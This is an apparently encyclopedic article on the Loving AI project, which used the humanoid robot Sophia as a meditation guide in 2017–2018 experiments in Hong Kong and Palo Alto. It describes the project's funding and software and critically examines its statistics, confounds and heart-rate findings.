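# The Loving AI project: testing the robot Sophia as a meditation guide

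## How the project began and what it set out to do

Loving AI was a research project that tested the humanoid robot Sophia as a meditation teacher. Julia Mossbridge, a cognitive neuroscientist, led it with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the developer Eddie Monroe and Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that makes Sophia. In 2017 and 2018, about sixty volunteers talked and meditated, one at a time, with Sophia or a laptop version of it, and filled in questionnaires before and afterwards. The team reported that on average people felt more love after the session than before, including what the project called unconditional love.

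The project also had a larger ambition, reflected in its full name, Developing LOVing INtelligent General AIs. "General" refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans. An interview with Mossbridge in The Daily Beast's *Can Your Robot Love You?* (2017) gives the aim as AI with "profound general intelligence as well as a radically positive attitude toward life". Eight months later, *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) described the more modest aim of using robots to express unconditional love toward people and help them reach greater well-being. These aims are separate, because a program can make a person feel loved without caring about anyone. The experiments tested only the effects on people.

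### Money and partners

In *Building What We Struggle to Be*, Mossbridge (2017) recalled that donors had approached her within the past year with seed funding for a series of projects on the power of unconditional love. Journalist Zara Stone's Forbes profile, *Everything You Need To Know About Sophia's Robot Love* (2018), dates the start to 2016 and describes the project as a challenge to program unconditional love into AI. According to Stone, Mossbridge's first reaction was that it sounded crazy, "but maybe".

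Mossbridge had some programming experience, but her training was in neuroscience and experimental psychology, so she went to Goertzel and Monroe, who were already working on OpenCog, an open-source software project aimed at AGI. She told The Daily Beast that the three of them applied together for the first year's funding. This differs slightly from the story that donors approached her, but both could be true if the donors invited an application. *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, the 2018 paper on both experiments by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, lists the Hummingbird Foundation as the funder, with the money passing through the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS). Mossbridge directed the Innovation Lab at IONS, a research institute in California. She called the initial sum tiny and doubted that a year would be long enough.

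The partners in 2017 were IONS, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation, and Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University helped run the first trials. Mossbridge and Goertzel had already presented the idea in public that April, when IONS's *Loving Artificial Intelligence* (2017) advertised AI "with the welfare of humanity coded into its very heart". By 2018 the partners had changed. Hanson Robotics' *Finding Your Zen with Sophia* lists Hanson AI, SingularityNET (an AI business that Sophia's creators were then promoting) and Lia, Inc., a company in Sebastopol, California, to which Mossbridge and Monroe belonged.

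The researchers who measured Sophia's effect on volunteers had ties to Hanson Robotics, the company that made the robot. Goertzel was its chief scientist as well as a founder of OpenCog, and a podcast listing, Human Current's *Loving AIs*, gives Mossbridge the title of lead "Robot Psychologist" at the company. Such ties are common in early work on a new technology, but they are a reason to look closely at how the researchers measured that effect.

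### The reasoning, step by step

Mossbridge started from the premise that unconditional love, which she described as "loving without strings attached", is rare. She thought most people could name only a few occasions for it, such as the first days with a newborn child who has done nothing wrong yet. If humans are not very good at loving this way, she reasoned, perhaps AI could let them experience being loved unconditionally. She presented the premise as common knowledge and cited no research for it.

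Definitions of unconditional love varied. Mossbridge equated it with *agape*, the Greek word for selfless love, and described it to Stone as a "subjective experience". In Big Think in 2023, she called it a "self-transcendent motivational state" that moves people toward compassion for themselves and others. Delorme (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, reported that some IONS staff thought it might be the belief and experience that "all is one". A feeling, a motive and a belief about the universe would each need a different test. Mossbridge also hoped that people would feel loved, but the questionnaires in the experiments measured how loving they felt, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that anyone felt loved by the robot.

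The project connects love to well-being through self-transcendence, a term from the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Maslow arranged human needs in a hierarchy, with physiological needs at the bottom, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualization, which is roughly the fulfilment of one's own potential. He later placed self-transcendence above all of these. Mossbridge and colleagues define it as detaching from the importance of oneself, seeing other people's perspectives and having feelings of care toward them. The team chose to start at the top of the hierarchy, on the theory that reaching self-transcendence can "bootstrap" the needs below it.

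For evidence, Goertzel and colleagues rely most on a study of a year-long community programme of personal practice. Participants who were more involved also had better physical and emotional health. When the researchers added self-transcendence to the analysis, it was the gain in self-transcendence that predicted the gain in health. This pattern, called mediation, is consistent with the idea that the programme worked by making people more self-transcendent, but it is still a correlation. People whose health improves for some other reason may well feel more connected to the world, and new friends made in the programme could have raised both self-transcendence and health.

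The other studies they cite are less relevant. One found that increases in forgiveness and spirituality predicted fewer symptoms of depression, but it did not measure self-transcendence directly. Several concern people under severe strain, including patients with intractable diseases, people with HIV, homeless adults and family caregivers in Korea. Such studies can show that more self-transcendent people tend to cope better, but they give little reason to expect that 15 minutes with a robot would improve anyone's health.

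By 2018 the claim had nevertheless become stronger. Mossbridge and colleagues wrote that even brief access to self-transcendent states can improve physical and psychological well-being. Their references include a study of mystical experiences under the hallucinogen psilocybin, which does concern a short episode. However, a drug produced the experience, and the change named in the study's title is in openness, a personality trait, rather than well-being.

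To reach such a state, the team pointed to meditation, prolonged eye-gazing and "deep listening", in which one person talks and the other listens without interrupting much. Mossbridge and colleagues observe that people traditionally learn these practices, at least at first, from a teacher they can see and who can see them. They add that visual contact may not always be necessary, and they call some reports that the practices work anecdotal. In *LovingAI*, Carole Griggs also connects the traditional teacher with the robot. Griggs had co-created iConscious, a model of stages of human consciousness, which the team used as the basis for Sophia's guided exercises.

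The last step was to use a robot as the teacher. Goertzel and colleagues argued that a humanoid robot is unusually well suited to the role because it combines speech, gesture, facial expression and tone of voice with software for recognizing the other person's emotions. In *The Making of Sophia*, Hanson Robotics pointed to robotic pets that had improved the well-being of dementia patients, but noted that few researchers had measured the emotional benefits of talking with a robot.

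Mossbridge and Goertzel also argued that a machine's limitations might help. People often feel judged by others, and human listeners get bored or try to fix things. Mossbridge described an ideal listener, a "perfect mirror", who sets aside their own thoughts and feelings, does not judge, listens closely and accepts the speaker as they are. Hardly any human can do this, but a robot has no thoughts of its own to set aside. Most of the first participants remarked that Sophia had no ulterior motives. Goertzel also cited the robot's patience and the experience of "being seen", which people can have even when the software does not fully understand what they are going through.

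Mossbridge and Goertzel both came to this explanation after watching the Hong Kong sessions. Mossbridge wrote that the team had not set out to build a perfect mirror, and Goertzel said his original idea of AIs expressing unconditional love had since become "more refined". They drew the explanation from the first experiment, so that experiment cannot also be used to test it.

Goertzel and colleagues imagined that, if the project worked, every person on the planet would eventually have one or more robot or avatar companions that offered love and understanding and guided their owners toward self-actualization.

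### Sophia and its software

David Hanson, a former designer for Disney, unveiled the robot Sophia in 2016. Small motors move its flexible rubber face, and the back of its head is transparent so visitors can see the machinery. Greshko (2018), in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human*, reports that Hanson modelled it partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife, and that he meant it to mimic social behaviour and inspire love and compassion. Sophia quickly became famous, and in October 2017, the month after the first Loving AI sessions, Saudi Arabia announced that it was making the robot a citizen.

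"Sophia" is the name of a character more than of a particular machine or program. By one count at least a dozen copies existed, in various stages of development. Goertzel told Quartz that the robot could run different code for different situations, and described three usual set-ups:

- a research platform that answers simple questions about what is in front of it;
- a reciter of speeches that people have written in advance, with software matching the facial expressions to the text;
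- a chatbot that picks a prewritten reply according to what the other person has said.

Hanson Robotics' *Sophia* calls the robot both a research platform and a "human-crafted science fiction character", and acknowledges that human writers write some of what the robot says.

Loving AI's Sophia had the same face as the Sophia seen on television but ran the project's own software. Stone, who met the robot in 2018, warned her readers that the Sophia of the TED talks "is not at home here", because the code that responded to users came from OpenCog and the Loving AI team. Hanson's robots generally also used OpenCog and ChatScript, a system for writing rule-based conversations, so the difference lay mainly in the dialogue and behaviour.

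Sophia's abilities were in dispute because the showmanship around the robot greatly exaggerated what its software could do. Hanson agreed on the *Tonight Show* that Sophia was "basically alive". Experts who had reviewed its open-source code told Quartz that it was best described as a chatbot with a face, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said it was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". Goertzel replied that he would not call any of it AGI, but that combining perception, action and dialogue in one robot was difficult and cutting-edge work.

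The dispute barely affects the experiments, since a scripted machine can still move people. A Quartz reporter who attended a public meditation session with Sophia in Hong Kong found it "a little hokey", but was surprised at how warmly visitors treated the robot even when its answers made no sense. The linguist Nick Enfield, who watched parts of the conversation, suggested that people forgive a robot's odd replies because they hold it less accountable than a person. The dispute matters much more for the larger ambition, which depends on what the software is and does.

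### The Institute of Noetic Sciences

Some of the project's vocabulary, such as "consciousness expansion" and "higher stages of personal development", is unusual in robotics and easier to follow with some knowledge of IONS. Apollo 14 astronaut Edgar Mitchell co-founded the institute in 1973 after an experience of interconnection and oneness. IONS's *Our Origins* describes the institute's work as applying scientific rigour to "inner space". Its researchers study meditation, healing and purported psychic phenomena such as extrasensory perception and psychokinesis.

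Before Loving AI, Mossbridge had worked on one such claim, known as presentiment, which holds that the body can respond to unpredictable events before they happen. Mossbridge, Tressoldi and Utts (2012), in *Predictive Physiological Anticipation Preceding Seemingly Unpredictable Stimuli*, pooled 26 reports published between 1978 and 2010. In many of these experiments, people saw arousing or neutral stimuli in an order designed to be unpredictable, while instruments recorded heart rate, pupil size or the electrical activity of the skin. The analysis tested whether the body's activity changed in the same direction before a stimulus as after it. Mossbridge, Tressoldi and colleagues (2014), including Dean Radin of IONS, wrote in *Predicting the unpredictable* that the body apparently can detect such events one to ten seconds ahead. According to *Investigating expectation effects using multiple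 physiological measures*, the assumptions behind this work would, if true, call into doubt theories in psychology and neuroscience.

Loving AI does not rely on presentiment at any point. Its questionnaires and heart monitors need judging on their own merits.

### What became of the project

In 2017, the team planned to enter the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for uses of AI against major social problems, and to see whether IBM's Watson tools could make the robot more intelligent. Stone reported in August 2018 that Loving AI was in the second round. Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Pittsburgh Boasts 7 Teams in the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE* puts the number of teams in that round at 59 worldwide. The Robot Report's *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE announces 10 semifinalist teams* (2020) lists the ten teams that judges chose from the remaining 34, and Loving AI is not among them. The only mental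 health project on the list, aifred health of Montreal, was developing a system to help physicians choose treatments for depression.

In May 2018, a month before the second experiment, developers opened a repository, OpenCog's *loving-ai-ghost* (2018), to move the project's ChatScript dialogues into Ghost, OpenCog's system for scripting conversation and controlling robots. The last change to the repository was on 22 February 2019, but Delorme wrote in June 2020 that Mossbridge was still working on the project.

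OpenCog now lists Ghost and the Hanson Robotics Sophia code under "Fossils", its heading for abandoned and obsolete components. The maintainers say that these experiments were educational and fun "but turned out to be unworkable", though parts might be worth salvaging. They were judging the software as a route to AGI, not whether people enjoyed meditating with the robot. Mossbridge wrote in Big Think in 2023 that if the team were starting over, it would connect Sophia to ChatGPT or train a small generative model on meditation, consciousness and well-being.

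## The 2017 Hong Kong experiment

The first ten volunteers met Sophia in a pilot at Hanson Robotics and Hong Kong Polytechnic University in the week of 4 September 2017. In a 2018 paper, Mossbridge and colleagues reported a first experiment with 26 people at the same university. They do not specify whether the pilot's ten participants are among the 26, but they may be, since the place and dates overlap. The pilot therefore cannot count as separate confirmation of the larger experiment.

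Mossbridge recalled asking students at the university and workers at Hong Kong's Science Park to talk with a robot for 15 minutes "for no pay". Text embedded in the 2018 paper's file, apparently from an earlier draft, lists a payment of 40 Hong Kong dollars, about US$5. Perhaps the team began paying people after the pilot. According to the same text, English was a second language for 16 of the 26 people.

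### One session from start to finish

Each participant signed a consent form and put on a Polar H7, a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat until the end of the session. They then filled in four online questionnaires on personal details, love, mood and resilience. The team took the love questions from the Fetzer love scale and added some on self-transcendence.

Each participant then spent 10 to 15 minutes with Sophia in a private room. A videographer was also present, and team members followed the transcript on a laptop from the hall. Sophia asked about awareness and consciousness and led exercises in meditation, visualization and relaxation. After each instruction, it paused for a set time but continued sooner if the participant spoke. According to Mossbridge, the robot never mentioned love.

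Afterwards the participant answered the love, mood and resilience questions again, took off the strap and talked with the team about the experience. The team planned to have independent coders judge participants' emotions from the videos. The results published in 2018 include neither the coders' judgements nor the resilience scores.

### How Sophia held a conversation

Google's speech-to-text software transcribed the participant's words, and a ChatScript program chose the reply using human-written rules that match what a person says to a response. In a sample rule on the *ChatScript* project page, if someone says they like spinach, the program asks whether they are a fan of the Popeye cartoons. Another rule provides the response if they say yes. The program needs no knowledge of spinach or Popeye to do this. In the experiment, ChatScript also controlled Sophia's emotional expressions and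 selected the exercises.

Carole Griggs and Ted Strauss wrote the conversations and meditations, drawing on the iConscious model. In BatGap's *Carole Griggs & Ted Strauss Transcript*, they say the model covers emotions, body, mind and personal uniqueness as well as consciousness. Quartz quoted typical instructions from a public session that December. Sophia asked a woman to notice "the feeling of silent, empty space" and told her not to worry if she was still conscious of her body.

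Accounts of the software differ slightly. In September 2017, Goertzel and colleagues credited the robot's intelligence to both ChatScript and OpenCog. Later, during the second experiment, Goertzel wrote that the pilot had used "a relatively simple chat-bot type control script" and that this had worked fine for such a narrow task. This description fits the 2018 paper, which names only ChatScript as the first experiment's dialogue engine.

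A camera in Sophia's chest tracked the participant's facial features, and the robot immediately copied their movements as closely as it could. The software did not infer what the person was feeling, so if a participant smiled out of embarrassment, Sophia would smile too. The second experiment added emotion detection.

The conversations often went wrong. The team released videos of three complete sessions, all with obvious errors, yet all three participants reported feeling more love afterwards. Nick Enfield, the linguist who thought people excuse a robot's odd replies, also thought such conversations keep going because people feel strongly obliged to answer questions. At the public session, Sophia often gave an irrelevant reply and then asked a question. People ignored the reply and answered the question. Goertzel told Quartz that Sophia asks so many questions because curiosity is meant to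 be one of its main personality traits. He added that the robot was not at its best that day, possibly because of microphone trouble.

The human partner did much to keep the conversation going, so a long and friendly conversation is weak evidence that the software understood anyone, though the person could still enjoy it.

### The pilot

Goertzel and colleagues reported that, on average, the ten participants felt more loving and were in a more pleasant mood after the session. They also felt more unconditional love for robots. Their hearts beat more slowly, and Mossbridge wrote that this was true of every participant. The team acknowledged that the results were "preliminary and inconclusive" because there were so few participants and no matched control group, though in the same paper they called the pilot "an exciting success".

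The finding about robots is weak evidence of a broader change in feeling. People may well think more warmly of robots after a quarter of an hour with a friendly one, without feeling any differently about other people or the world.

Mossbridge's team also changed the robot during the pilot, adding blink mirroring the night before the last three participants came, because people who synchronize their blinks tend to feel closer. Mossbridge reported that those three felt the strongest connection with Sophia. The blinking might explain this, but three people is a very small sample, and they differed from the first seven in other ways, including the day they came. The team had also tried the feature themselves and decided it was "a huge addition" before they interviewed anyone about it.

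During the session with one of those three, Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, noticed from the hall that the transcript had not moved for eight minutes. He refreshed the browser, but nothing happened. Through the window in the door, he saw the participant sitting with his eyes closed, looking serene. Sophia's eyes were closed too, because the new blink mirroring also copied closed eyes. Monroe hesitated to disturb them, then prompted the robot to go on, and the rest of the session ran normally. The participant later described a transcendent experience.

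Monroe suspected that the experience might have been less profound if Sophia had not malfunctioned. If so, the pilot's most striking result was due in good part to Sophia's silence. Sophia gave no guidance for eight minutes, more than half the planned length of a session, and the man could not see the robot mirroring him while his eyes were closed. Sophia may still have mattered, since it had led him into the meditation and he may have felt its presence, but the session is poor evidence for the value of its conversation.

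### The results for 26 people

Mossbridge and colleagues used paired t-tests for the full experiment. A paired t-test subtracts each person's score before the session from their score after it, then compares the average change with how much the changes vary between people. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true average change were zero.

The paper reports p-values but no effect sizes or average scores, so readers cannot tell how many points love scores rose. The p-values still set a lower limit on one kind of effect size, the average change measured in standard deviations of the changes. The t statistic equals the average change divided by (the standard deviation of the changes / √n), where n is the number of people, so dividing t by √n gives this effect size. The last column of the table lists the results, assuming two-sided tests and usable data from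 all 26 people.

| Measure | Average change | p-value | Size of change, in standard deviations of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Up | Below 0.002 | At least 0.68 |
| Pleasant mood | Up | Below 0.005 | At least 0.60 |
| Unconditional love | Up | Below 0.02 | At least 0.49 |
| Arousal | Slightly down | Above 0.40 | At most 0.17 |
| SDNN (heart rate variability) | Up | Below 0.02 | At least 0.49 |
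| LF power (heart rate variability) | Up | Below 0.02 | At least 0.49 |

These changes are fairly consistent for a small experiment, but they may not be large. If nearly everyone's love score rose by a fraction of a point, the standardized figure would still be high. Running six tests also makes a false positive more likely. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for this, would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008. Love and pleasant mood meet that threshold, but the published figures are too imprecise to show whether unconditional love and the heart measures do.

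### What else could have caused the change

A before-and-after design shows that people changed during the session, but not whether the robot caused the change. The participants sat down, meditated and talked about themselves to an attentive listener. They also met a famous robot, which most people would find exciting. Some may have arrived tense about the chest strap or the camera and relaxed once they knew what to expect. Mossbridge was not surprised that people felt good when someone kind and attentive asked about their lives. She thought the feelings of love were what needed explaining.

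Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. The recruitment material did not give the exact purpose, and nobody told participants that the session concerned self-transcendence. But they answered the same questions about love just before and just after meeting Sophia, so they could easily have guessed how the team hoped their answers would change.

Goertzel and colleagues addressed the possibility that participants were telling them what they wanted to hear. Participants' arousal, meaning how energized or agitated they felt, did not change. The team considered this a good sign because they would have been more worried about such answers "if everything changed in a positive direction".

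The scoring of the mood questionnaire undermines this reply. People rate 16 adjectives from 1 to 4, according to how well each describes their mood. As Mayer and Cavallaro (2019), in *Brief Mood Introspection Scale (BMIS)*, explain, the pleasantness score uses all 16 and reverses the eight unpleasant ones. The arousal score uses only 12:

- it adds the ratings for active, lively, peppy, loving and caring;
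- it also adds those for sad, gloomy, nervous, jittery and fed up;
- it reverses the ratings for calm and tired.

Suppose a participant who is eager to please moves every answer one step in the pleasant direction. Their pleasantness score rises by 16 points. On the arousal scale, the five pleasant adjectives add five points and the five unpleasant ones subtract five. Feeling calmer subtracts a point and feeling less tired adds one, so the arousal score does not change. This participant would therefore produce the same pattern that reassured the team, a rise in pleasantness with no change in arousal.

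The team also treated the arousal result differently a year later. The 2018 paper lists a fall in arousal as a prediction that the data did not confirm. The gains in love and in pleasant mood are not fully independent, because "loving" and "caring" both count toward the pleasantness score.

A sceptical participant in the pilot provides better evidence against people-pleasing, because he was probably too blunt to flatter anyone. He wrote "AI IS FAKE" on his first questionnaire and said at the end that he felt disconnected from Sophia. His love score still rose and his heart rate fell. Mossbridge concluded, "He didn't want to be affected, but he was." But he had also spent the session sitting and talking like everybody else, so his results do not show that the robot was responsible.

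The team could have tested whether the robot had an effect by randomly assigning people to Sophia or to a recording of the same meditation. Larger gains in the Sophia group would have been evidence that it did. A third group that only rested would have shown how much the meditation contributed.

### What the heart measurements mean

The heart data matter because participants could not easily fake them. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. SDNN is the standard deviation of those intervals, and low-frequency (LF) power measures the part of the variation that comes in slow waves, each lasting roughly 7 to 25 seconds. Mossbridge and colleagues interpreted the rise in both measures as a sign of lower cognitive load, or mental effort.

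Slow breathing can have the same effect. The heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows down as they breathe out, so each breath produces a wave in the heart rate. At 16 breaths a minute, each wave lasts less than four seconds, which is too short to count toward LF power, but at eight breaths a minute it lasts seven and a half seconds, which is long enough. *Effects of slow breathing rate on heart rate variability* compared these two rates in patients with high blood pressure and found more LF power at the slower one. Slower breathing also makes the waves bigger, which can raise SDNN.

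*How Breath-Control Can Change Your Life* (Zaccaro, Piarulli and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 15 studies of healthy people who deliberately slowed their breathing to ten breaths a minute or fewer. Overall, heart rate variability increased, and people reported more comfort, relaxation and pleasantness. Slow breathing might therefore also explain part of the change in mood. The review excluded kinds of meditation that slow the breath without any instruction to do so.

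The breathing explanation has a weakness, because the Hong Kong team compared heart measures before and after the session, and some effects of slow breathing fade once it stops. In *Slow-Paced Breathing and Autonomic Function in People Post-stroke*, 15 minutes of slow breathing raised both SDNN and LF power, but afterwards only SDNN stayed up, while LF power returned to its starting level. In *Acute effects of resonance frequency breathing on cardiovascular regulation*, slow breathing raised LF power without a significant change in SDNN. Breathing could most easily explain both Hong Kong results if participants were still breathing slowly when the session ended, but the team did not report breathing rates.

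Other causes are possible too. Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context*, warn that different bodily states can produce identical values, and that heart rate itself influences LF power. Together with the slower heartbeats in the pilot, the readings suggest that participants were more relaxed at the end than at the start. The readings cannot show whether anyone felt love, or whether Sophia, the meditation or simply sitting down had relaxed the participants.

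## The 2018 Palo Alto experiment: robot, animated face and voice compared

In June 2018 the team ran a second experiment, at Sofia University in Palo Alto, California. Mossbridge and colleagues analysed results from 35 people, who each spent about 25 minutes with one of three conversation partners:

- Sophia the robot;
- an avatar on a laptop, with Sophia's voice and an animated face;
- the same voice from a laptop with a blank black screen.

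The same dialogue software ran all three. As in Hong Kong, participants answered questions about mood and love before and after the session.

The voice-only group made this a better experiment than the first, because its members also sat, meditated and answered the same questions. If rest, meditation or a wish to please the researchers were enough to raise the scores, this group's scores should have risen too.

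Marilyn Schlitz, the university's dean of transpersonal psychology, welcomed the visitors. In *Making Friends with Robots* (2019), she wrote that Sophia "runs on algorithms programmed for unconditional love, empathy, and compassion". Transpersonal psychology studies spiritual and self-transcendent experience, so people who volunteered there may have been unusually receptive to the exercises.

### How the software chose its next step

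The algorithms were more mundane than Schlitz's description suggests. OpenPsi, the part of OpenCog that selects actions, replaced the ChatScript program used in Hong Kong. It keeps a list of goals, each with an "urge", a level that represents how important the goal is at that moment. Rules connect goals to actions in this form:

Context + Action → Goal satisfaction

The context was what the participant said and the emotion the software detected. The action was something for Sophia to say or a facial expression for her to make, and the goal was often to complete part of the dialogue.

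In an invented example, Sophia has proposed a meditation, and the participant answers, "I'm not sure I can do this." Two rules fit this context. One links reassurance to the goal of starting the meditation, and the other links a question about the person's doubts to the goal of learning how they feel. If starting the meditation has the higher urge, OpenPsi chooses reassurance. Once the participant agrees to try, that goal is satisfied, so its urge drops and another goal takes priority.

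An urge here is a number attached to a task. The procedure is the same whether the goal is to comfort someone or to sell them a phone. Goertzel wrote during the study that this was "frankly not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog", but that it let the team combine perception, action and language more flexibly than the earlier script had. The words and facial movements still came from a stock the team had prepared.

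### Reading faces and copying them

The new version of Sophia also had software meant to detect emotions. Cameras in the robot's eyes, or the laptop's webcam, filmed the participant's face, and a neural network assigned a probability to each of seven labels: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral.

The network was trained on two collections of labelled faces. CK+ contains 593 sequences in which a face moves from neutral to a full expression. FER2013 contains 28,709 examples that its makers found through Google Image Search and human labellers sorted by emotion. When the team tested the network on a fifth of the training data, its output matched the label 63.17% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven labels. It was most accurate on happy faces. The test did not measure how well the network classified the faces of people who had just been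 meditating, or whether those people felt what their faces suggested.

The robot and the animated face used the network's output to mirror the participant. The software picked the strongest emotion and gradually produced a matching expression of similar intensity, which peaked about two seconds later. Unlike in Hong Kong, it did not copy blinks or closed eyes. The researchers hoped that mirroring would help people feel connected and understood by stimulating mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we do something and when we see someone else do it. They said they had not tested this idea.

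Accounts differ on which emotions Sophia mirrored. According to the 2018 paper, Sophia's expression matched whichever of the seven emotions was strongest. Mossbridge wrote in Big Think in 2023 that the robot did not mirror anger or disgust. That would be a sensible precaution for a meditation guide, but the paper mentions no such exception.

### What changed during the sessions

Across all 35 people, average scores rose for both love (p < 0.05) and unconditional love (p < 0.008). Calculated the same way as the Hong Kong figures, the average increases were at least 0.34 standard deviations of the changes for love and at least 0.48 for unconditional love. The minimum for love is half the Hong Kong one, while the minimum for unconditional love is about the same.

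The increase in pleasant mood was not significant in Palo Alto (p > 0.65, or p > 0.20 after the team removed an outlier), although mood had clearly improved in Hong Kong. Arousal again fell slightly but not significantly. Hanson Robotics wrote that participants had "higher levels of happiness" after talking with Sophia, but the paper reports no significant rise in either pleasant mood or detected happiness.

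The team also tracked the network's emotion readings at 20 points in the session. Anger and disgust fell significantly. Surprise fell with borderline significance, and fear fell, but not significantly. Sadness rose (p < 0.005), which the team had not predicted.

### Sadness and love

Surprisingly, participants whose faces showed more sadness and less happiness than their own baseline when they opened their eyes after the second of two meditations tended to report larger gains in love. Together, the two facial readings accounted for about 31% of the variation in how much people's love scores changed (r² = 0.311).

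Perhaps these participants were moved, as people are at a wedding or a reunion, and looked solemn because the experience mattered to them. Or they may simply have been relaxed. After a deep meditation the face goes slack and the mouth may turn down slightly, and networks trained on FER2013 often confuse sad and neutral faces. If that happened here, the "sadness" reading may have measured how deeply someone had relaxed, and people who relaxed more may have felt more loving. Averaging over many video frames would not remove the error, because the network would misclassify the same kind of face in the same way each time.

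The other readings have a similar problem. The seven probabilities normally add up to one, so when the probability of anger falls, at least one other must rise. A person straining to follow a robot's speech may frown, and a network may label the frown as anger. When the person relaxes and stops frowning, the anger reading falls and other readings, including sadness, can rise, even if the person hasn't become less angry or more sad.

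The paper does not specify when the researchers chose to use sadness and happiness at the end of the second meditation. They predicted that changes in detected emotions would be related to changes in feelings, but did not state which emotions or the direction of the relationship in their published hypothesis. They made four attempts at prediction, and the result remains significant after correction for four. But seven emotions can form 21 pairs, and a session has many moments to choose from. If the team looked through the data before choosing, a correction for four attempts is too small.

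### Did the technology cause the effect?

Mossbridge and colleagues argue that the effects with the robot and the animated face "were due to the technology itself, rather than response bias or experimenter style". They base this on the difference between these two groups and the voice-only group, and on the link between facial readings and love.

| Result | Robot | Animated face | Voice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
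| Love | Up, not significant | Up, not significant | Flat |
| Unconditional love | Up, p below 0.05 | Up, p below 0.07 | Barely up |
| r² for sadness and happiness predicting change in love | 0.482 | 0.713 | 0.048 |
| Estimated number of people | 14 | 11 | 10 |

The pattern does favour the team's view. Listening to a voice and meditating was apparently not enough to raise the scores much.

But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Suppose scores rise by 2 points in a robot group and by 0.5 in a voice group, with standard errors of 0.9 and 1.0. Only the first rise is significant. The difference between the rises is 1.5 points, but its standard error is about 1.35 because it combines the uncertainty in both groups, so the difference could easily be chance. The right test compares the changes in the groups directly, and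 the paper reports no such test.

The groups were also very small. Mossbridge and colleagues do not give their sizes, but readers can estimate them from the published statistics. For a regression with two predictors and n people, the p-value is:

p = (1 − r²)^((n − 3)/2)

The group sizes can be estimated from the formula that relates the p-value to r² and the number of people, assuming that all 35 people had usable data. For the robot group, r² is 0.482 and the reported p-value is below 0.03. A group of 14 would give p = 0.027, while 13 would give 0.037, which is too high. For the animated face, a group of 11 would give 0.0068, just under the reported limit of 0.007. That leaves 10 people for the voice-only group, which would give 0.84, consistent with the reported value of above 0.80. The formula also reproduces the published result for all 35 people, p = 0.0026.

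With only ten people, the voice-only group was very unlikely to produce a significant result. If sadness and happiness had predicted love as well there as in the whole sample (r² = 0.311), the p-value would still have been 0.27. A p-value below 0.05 would have required an r² above about 0.57. The actual r² was much lower, and the relationships ran in the opposite direction, so the groups may really have differed, but ten people are too few to be sure.

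Schlitz called the work "a controlled study", but Mossbridge and colleagues do not report whether they assigned people to the three partners at random. If participants could choose, or if the robot was available only on certain days, the groups may have differed from the start. Even with random assignment, a volunteer who had heard that Sophia was on campus might well have felt less loving out of disappointment at facing a black screen instead.

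The questionnaire may also have favoured a partner with a face. The unconditional love score covered feelings toward other humans, animals and inanimate objects, including robots and avatars. The paper does not report these answers separately, so, as in the Hong Kong pilot, part of the rise may reflect only warmer feelings toward robots.

The voice-only partner lacked both a face and mirroring, so any real difference between the groups could come from eye contact, the copied expressions or just having something interesting to look at. There is also little sign that the robot's body mattered, since the results with a face on a laptop were similar.

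### What mirroring predicted

The team then tested whether mirroring was related to mood. They ran the emotion network on videos of the participant and of Sophia or the animated face, and calculated how closely the two matched for each of the seven emotions. Together, the seven scores predicted the change in pleasant mood (r² = 0.676, p < 0.008).

The r² of 0.676 is high partly because the formula uses seven predictors. If the predictors are unrelated to the outcome, the average r² is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of people. The published p-value implies about 23 people, so chance alone would give an average of 7/22, or about 0.32. The standard adjustment for this lowers 0.676 to about 0.52. That is still a substantial relationship, and the p-value already allows for the number of predictors, but a formula with seven predictors fitted to about 23 people may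 predict much less well in a new group.

The degree of mirroring significantly predicted mood for two individual emotions. Closer matching of surprise went with a more pleasant mood, and closer matching of fear went with a less pleasant one. Hanson Robotics reported the fear result accurately but also listed happiness as an emotion that was better to mirror, although it was not a significant predictor in the paper. Perhaps frightened people do not want to see a frightened face. It is equally possible that people who were uneasy throughout gave the robot more fear to copy and also ended in a worse mood. If Mossbridge's later account is right and Sophia never mirrored anger or disgust, the figures for those two emotions, out of seven, did not measure deliberate mirroring.

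### Later studies of robot and AI guides

Other researchers have since randomly assigned people to different machines. The closest parallel to Palo Alto is *Advanced robot interfaces are unnecessary for effective psychological health interventions* (2026), in which 49 young adults with depressive symptoms used a text chatbot, an audio bot or a video telepresence robot. All three delivered the same six sessions of an exercise meant to reduce negative interpretations of events. Symptoms fell substantially in every group, and a Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that the type of machine made no difference. The result is a reason to doubt that a face necessarily helps, although the exercise was not meditation and the study was not about love.

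In *Robots as Mental Health Coaches*, Klęczek, Rice and Alimardani (2024) compared a Pepper robot with a laptop for a four-minute breathing exercise. Their analysis covered 36 students. The two groups did not differ significantly in how stressed they reported feeling, but their skin and brain measurements did differ. Students with the laptop tended to become less aroused, and some seemed bored. Some students with the robot became calm, while others became excited, possibly because a robot was new to them. The same excitement could have affected a first meeting with Sophia.

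A physical robot may be better at keeping people interested. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, people stuck to a course of cognitive behavioural therapy better with a robot than with an on-screen avatar that looked the same. They were also more satisfied with the robot and had a better working relationship with it. Their mood did not differ between the two conditions, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

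*Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing* (Bodala, Churamani and Gunes, 2020) describes a five-week study that compared a human mindfulness coach with a robot that an experienced coach operated remotely. Participants liked both but rated the human significantly higher, according to *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2022). The study only partly tests Mossbridge's idea of the robot as a perfect mirror, because a person with ordinary human judgements was speaking through the robot.

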